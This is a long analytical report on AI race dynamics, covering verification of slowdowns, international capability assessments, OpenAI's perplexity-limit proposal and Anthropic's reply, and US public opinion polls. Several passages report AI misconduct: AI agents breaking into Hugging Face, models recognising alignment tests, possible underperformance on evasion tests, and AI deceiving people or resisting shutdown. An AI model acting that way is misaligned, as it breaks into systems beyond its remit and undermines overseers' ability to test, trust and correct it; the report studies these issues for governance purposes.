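In the model, a firm loses nothing by being observed. A real developer that lets rivals observe it may reveal how its systems work, and a government may reveal much more. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and often no arrangement does both. They find evidence of this tradeoff in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

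AI restraint is probably hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but two data centers can look identical from outside even when one serves customers and the other trains a more powerful model. Telling them apart may require access to the software, which would make the model easier to steal.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks a state takes by working with a rival on AI safety. The work may make everyone's AI more powerful, because some safety methods also improve performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, improved both safety and performance. The work may also help the rival more than the state itself, which matters most to whichever side is ahead. Testing whether a model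 could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon can expose national security secrets unrelated to AI. A rival could also hide a backdoor in anything the two sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research into verification methods, along with shared protocols, may be among the safest areas for cooperation. This is more encouraging for designing inspections than for carrying them out. American and Chinese scientists could develop a verification method together without showing each other their models, but a government that later agreed to use the method would still have to allow inspections.

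Cold War rivals sometimes made inspections acceptable by restricting what inspectors could see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The planes carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country being observed can examine the plane beforehand or supply its own aircraft instead. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control agreements.

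For AI, the equivalent would be an inspection that reveals little more than whether a rival is holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, the only news that matters is that the other firm has stopped. A firm does not need to know how capable its rival's models are, so an inspection could confirm restraint without revealing the rival's position in the race. That would avoid the information hazard in the race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues.

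Such a check is easier to design for a full stop than for the slower pace that Amodei proposes. A company that has stopped large training runs should have idle or reassigned chips. But a company training at 70 percent of its former speed looks much like one at full speed, and better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. To confirm the slower pace, a checker would have to know what each run achieved, which is close to what companies most want to hide.

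*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers building the checks into AI chips by giving each one a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and could report compliance without revealing the model or its data. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and it would not detect work done on a hidden stock of ordinary chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track chips to verify compliance. They too list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback.

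The other approach is to let a trusted outsider see the secrets and publish only conclusions, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Those are also the facts a competitor would need to judge Anthropic's pace. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture details.

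This improves on promises, but it was set up to assess risks and safety practices, and a report on those may not tell OpenAI whether Anthropic has slowed down. Anthropic also learns nothing about OpenAI's pace until OpenAI keeps its own promise and its evaluators publish comparable findings. CNA notes that researchers worry about companies' influence over such reviews, since the companies control access to sensitive information. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while evaluators depend on a voluntary invitation that the company can withdraw.

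The method lacks an evaluator that both the US and Chinese governments would let inside, and trust between them is low. The Trump administration has answered calls to slow down by saying that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that treats China as a player that never stops, and a government convinced of this would race however good the monitoring was. Amodei supports trying to coordinate with China but also wants to keep advanced chips from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown on those terms was meant to preserve an American lead. A report published in July 2026 called instead for a "verified slowdown" by both countries, in which companies in several countries would advance slowly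 over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Throughout that time, both governments would have to accept checks on the technology they most want to protect.

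## Where a common picture of AI capabilities comes from

Rivals who want to match each other's restraint need an account of AI capabilities that they both accept. Governments learn about these capabilities mainly from company reports, tests by government institutes, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Developers see the most evidence, but rival governments have little reason to trust them, while the UN panel is much more widely accepted but sees far less of the evidence.

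### Company reports and government tests

Several developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for such a capability. Novices simulate the main steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much more often those with the model succeed.

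Companies then summarize such evidence in risk reports, which outsiders can only partly check. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a February 2026 report. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. Governments reading the report have to trust Anthropic and METR about that evidence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, which cites The Information.

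Government institutes can test some models before release, but their access depends on companies and politics. Linford (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that the US government had asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute and dropped that request in October 2026. Even a close ally can therefore lose access to new American models when the US government objects. China is in a weaker position because it never joined the network of safety institutes that the United States, Britain and others formed in 2024.

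### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to review the science. According to Pouget and colleagues, experts from many institutions wrote the interim version. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was excessively negative. The writers used only published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data.

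The 2026 edition groups the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The edition leaves open some questions that matter for security, such as whether AI has so far helped cyberattackers more than defenders. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, had declined to back this one. Its supporters included China and the United Kingdom.

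The UN General Assembly established its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. AP (2026) reported that China and America's European allies voted in favor, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Two Chinese experts sit on the panel, as do two Americans, despite the US government's opposition.

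In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, which is a long wait in this field, but the panel can work faster on single topics. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it presented a report on AI agents and loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system. Bengio leads both international assessments, so agreement between them is weaker evidence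 than agreement between independent bodies would be.

Pouget and colleagues had recommended that member states be deeply involved in a slow, broad UN report, while independent scientists wrote a faster one on advanced AI. The UN instead gave the broad report to independent scientists. This protects the content from political bargaining, but a government can more easily ignore a report whose wording it has not approved.

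The panel has also become part of an argument about who should govern AI. In late November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026). Russia had proposed the draft, which supported the panel and a related UN dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The EU had welcomed the panel's creation in February, so the vote is a poor measure of confidence in the science.

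### Does shared science lead to cooperation?

The ozone layer is the best historical case for scientific assessment. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out these gases. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gave much of the credit to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. Some of these experts held posts in the UN Environment Programme and US agencies, where they could shape policy directly.

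The timing complicates this account, because governments signed the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They therefore acted on a partial and disputed picture. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argued that how advocates framed the uncertain science mattered more than any consensus among scientists.

The incentives were also unusually favorable. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that controls on ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. With those payoffs, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody could have estimated the benefits without the science, but the United States already had an interest in acting before the science revealed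 it.

Climate change shows how little a shared assessment may achieve when the incentives are worse. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, while the benefits go to everyone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the science since 1988, and representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. Its first report helped produce the UN climate convention of 1992. Yet the world emitted over 60 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990, and the United States has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

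Government approval also has drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues note that an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the panel of understating climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. On that schedule, an AI assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would finish between late 2027 and late 2029.

These cases suggest that a scientific assessment can help governments discover that restraint is in their interest but cannot create that interest. This is a narrower claim than that of Pouget and colleagues, who call shared science a precondition for progress. Strong evidence that loss of control of AI was close would resemble the ozone science, because it would give each developer a selfish reason to be careful.

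### Why outsiders see only part of the picture

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that long trends are hard to follow on a single benchmark, because each one covers a narrow range of abilities and the best models soon score close to the maximum. The paper addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but cautions that a model's score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

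METR instead measures how long a task would take a human programmer, and finds the longest tasks that a model can complete. METR is running out of hard tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally*, questions whether hours are the natural unit of capability, since by that measure the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

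Governments concerned about security also need to know whether a model would help a novice build a weapon or a skilled team break into a defended network, and most benchmarks don't measure this. Trials with real people come closer, but they take longer to run than benchmarks, and governments may have good reasons to keep the results secret.

Forecasts could fill some of the gaps, but recent ones have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Expert forecasters with strong records and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September,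 models had reached 94 percent. A government that discounted company leaders' predictions as marketing would have had a less accurate picture than one that believed them, though 18 months is too short to show that this will continue.

Regulators once hoped to predict capabilities from computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this worked for a time. Developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Regulators could track the chips and energy this required, and known formulas roughly predicted the result. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer. President Biden's revoked order on AI and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both used a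 threshold of 10²⁶, which alone would not have covered most of these models.

Outsiders may have no way to test the unreleased models that Axios described. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to two internal models, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A rival can learn from such a reference that a model exists, but not how capable it is.

Another problem with behavioral tests is that the model may recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily act differently. But its good behavior is then weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere, and a government that distrusts the developer has a reason to dismiss that evidence.

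### The dispute over a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would avoid some of these problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on it in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30. Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits would be based on perplexity, together with other tests. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

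Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is called the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 here. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

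Pachocki published losses for several OpenAI models. Assuming natural logarithms, they convert as follows:

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

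These differences look small, but they compound over a text. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the model assigns a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher.

Pachocki argues that this number will stay informative after today's benchmarks become obsolete, because new abilities have tended to emerge as loss falls. It would also work no matter how much of the research AI did by itself. Pachocki thinks AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than methods for monitoring it can improve. The first limit would therefore stay in place until developers reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

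But nobody knows in advance which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki does not know which to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the climate experiments, groups cooperated when they knew where the threshold for disaster lay. An agreed loss limit would give developers a precise number to coordinate on, but they would be no more certain than before of where the danger lies.

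Companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Average loss also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 99, the average is 0.99 when the passage is divided into 100 tokens and 1.10 when it is divided into 90, though the model has predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, but every company would have to keep that text out of its training data. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only 17 percent if it were 0.4.

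Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, gives the figures:

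| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. When Epoch AI launched its index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, o3 could handle tasks about five times as long as GPT-4.5 could. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable. But a safety limit has to rule out dangerous capability, and a high loss doesn't do that, because a model with a high loss may still be capable.

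Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could adjust their training to make the measured loss look worse without weakening the model, and they would lose almost nothing by doing so, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

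Anthropic's tests offer some support for this last objection. Its automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. A limit that pushed companies toward smaller pretrained models might therefore make AI less safe. But Kaplan cautions that larger models are more aware of being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not measure progress made outside pretraining, and had proposed using it with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. They differ mainly on how much weight to give loss, and recent history partly supports both. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.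 Loss has since fallen steeply again, so the same limit would have caught much of the progress in 2026.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they have the problems that perplexity was meant to avoid. Capability scores depend on benchmarks that become less informative over time, and a model that recognizes a test of evasion may perform below its ability. Only the company can observe how fast its research is going, so Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the laboratories.

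Publishing loss figures could also intensify the race. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer view of its position. They show a sharp acceleration in 2026 and an unreleased model ahead of the public ones. In the race models, such news could lead a close rival to cut precautions. Anthropic's first visible response was instead to publish its own curve within two weeks, and it had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI improving itself (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). One exchange between two companies that already favored slower progress is weak evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would respond.

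Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen if one did not. Amodei, who called the perplexity measure a step toward a common yardstick, would settle such questions by law. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

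## What the public believes and how information changes it

Amodei's law would need votes from legislators, who answer to a public that doesn't follow the technical evidence on AI progress. Polls cover what people know about AI, how much they worry about it and what they want done, and these can vary independently. A person can worry a lot about AI while knowing little about it, or while still wanting their own country to build it faster.

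### What people know about AI capabilities

For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, pollsters asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 when AI would be able to do each of 16 things, some of which it could already do. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, but fewer knew about the abilities that matter most for loss of control. Just under half knew that AI could deceive people, and fewer still knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

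| | 12–16 correct | 8–11 correct | 0–7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to build expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Would never build superhuman AI, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

The best-informed people were the most cautious, but their knowledge may not be the reason. They were also older and more likely to have a college degree. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so people who already feared AI had an advantage. Low scorers also saw less value in most of the benefits, which suggests that some of them had no firm views about AI at all. (For expert-level AI, the survey report says that 71 percent of the best-informed group were cautious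 in this sense, but the group's answers then add up to 109 percent. The average for all adults implies about 62.)

By contrast, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were more likely than low scorers to support unrestricted development (46 percent versus 39 percent). Among people who worked in AI, support was 52 percent. AI workers have a financial interest in whether development is restricted, and some self-described experts are probably overconfident.

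The public also expects slower progress than forecasters do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. Yet all three groups expected the best model to handle tasks of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. The public's answers imply that task length would double within eight months and then take about seven years to double again. The strongest publicly available models already often finish tasks of at least eight hours, so 2037 looks much too late.

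Many people have not noticed how much AI has improved. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who said AI outperforms people rose for only one task, helping students with homework, and only from 26 to 29 percent (Gallup, 2026). Some of these answers may express dislike of AI more than a judgment of its ability.

### How much people worry, and about what

Most Americans have heard about AI, and more expect it to do harm than good. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 78 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Asked about its effect on the country over the next ten years, 42 percent expected a negative effect and 17 percent a positive one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative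 than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021.

Worry about AI does not consistently rise or fall with use. In a March 2026 poll, 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62 percent of those who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves (YouGov, 2026). By contrast, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future.

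The AI incidents of summer 2026 barely changed average public opinion. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the warnings about rogue AI agents, 53 percent said so (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opinion had already become more negative before the incidents. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, sent out in May, nearly four in ten believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

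Estimates of how many people fear extinction depend heavily on the question. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a September Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)). In a poll that YouGov (2026) finished on June 1, 22 percent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50 percent disagreed. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the 73 percent includes many who do not expect a catastrophe.

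Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A year earlier, nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

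Fear of losing control of AI and fear of a foreign attack affect coordination differently, because only loss of control would harm both sides in a race. Someone who fears a Chinese attack may conclude that the United States must stay ahead, but polls that measure only "concern" group that person with someone who wants a worldwide pause.

### What people want done

A large majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's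 September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

This preference predates most of the evidence for it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, before the summer's incidents. In August 2023, when models were far weaker, 72 percent of voters already wanted to slow AI down, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but people evidently did not need an accurate picture of AI capabilities to want caution.

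Public support for developing AI carefully falls when caution might mean losing to China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. In 2024, Public First offered a choice in which responsible development might let countries like China take the lead. Only 35 percent chose responsible development, while 43 percent preferred to stay at the frontier. The polls are more than a year apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found both attitudes in one September survey, in which Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

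These answers make sense if respondents, like players in a trust game, fear being the only side to hold back. They would look contradictory if the only choice were whether the United States should slow down alone. Neither Fox nor Public First asked respondents about a slowdown that China would match, so their results cannot show how much support an international agreement would have.

### Telling people that powerful AI is close

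If people underestimate how soon AI will transform the economy, correcting them might lead them to demand more action. Menon and Zhang (2025) tested this with a survey experiment in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to let AI replace workers in many professions, including software engineering, teaching and nursing. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, the control, received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

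Earlier dates did not significantly increase worry about job loss or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found that date more believable.

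ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the 2060 forecast made people worry more about job losses within the next decade than the 2026 one did. This is odd, because anyone who took the 2060 date literally had less reason to worry about the next ten years. Perhaps the distant date made automation in general seem more serious. The difference may also be due to chance, since one forecast's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even if the two effects don't really differ.

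The experiment was large enough to detect a large increase in public demand but not a modest shift. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, two groups would have to differ by almost 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment would detect a true difference of 8 points about four times in five. It would usually have missed the effect of a forecast that moved support for retraining by 3 points, though 3 points could matter in a close vote.

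The result on worry might not hold today. In March 2024 it was easy to dismiss a claim that AI could replace nurses within two years, and people have since seen much more capable systems. But nearly eight in ten Americans in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, so a warning would be less new to them. The finding about policy seems more likely to last, because preferences stayed the same even when concern rose. However, Menon and Zhang asked mainly about remedies for unemployment, and people might respond differently to evidence that AI was escaping human control.

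### Information that did change opinion

Other experiments have changed opinion by telling people what automation would do, and the direction of the change depended on the message. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labor market. Their concern fell, although the response depended on their prior beliefs. The paper first appeared in July 2022, so the reassuring findings predate ChatGPT. The result still shows that better information does not always make people more afraid.

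*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a replacement for human workers raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. Participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment also read about AI replacing workers, but did not change their policy views. The results may differ because regulating AI is a more obvious response to the threat than retraining or a basic income. Or perhaps only knowledgeable people could connect the threat to a policy, in which case an average over everyone would hide the effect.

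People also judge information by its source. In American survey data from 2023, Bullock and colleagues found that support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems was higher among people who saw more risk and among those who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. These are correlations, but they suggest a problem for the company leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026. According to Quinnipiac, 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. University researchers were among the most trusted sources on AI safety in the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, although one in five respondents trusted nobody.

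### Do worried people want cooperation?

Fear of AI can make people more supportive of its use by their own military. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, the United States, Taiwan and six European countries. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from decision support without lethal force to weapons that kill without human approval. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Their explanation is that some people see the risks as a reason their country needs the technology.

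That explanation fits the race models, since the danger and the winner's advantage can rise together, but the study does not test it directly. People who think AI is powerful may rate everything about it more highly, including its risks and its military value. Perceived benefits were the strongest predictor of support for military AI, and hawkish views on foreign policy also increased it. People can support military AI and still want limits on it. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, so a treaty on such weapons would probably have more public support than one on military AI in general.

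Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked more directly about international rules. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

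Safety mattered most when people chose between proposals. They chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred international to national rules, but by only about 3 points. This preference was stronger for AI in war, where one country's choices most clearly affect others.

The average does not reflect opinion in the countries that matter most for an AI race. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries'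 competitive position.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable put more weight on safety, while those who favored international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, put more weight on international rules. Convincing American voters that AI is dangerous may therefore win support for stricter rules at home but not for an agreement with China. Only 5 percent of voters in the Annenberg survey thought AI would improve relations between the two countries.

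### How opinion could reach policy

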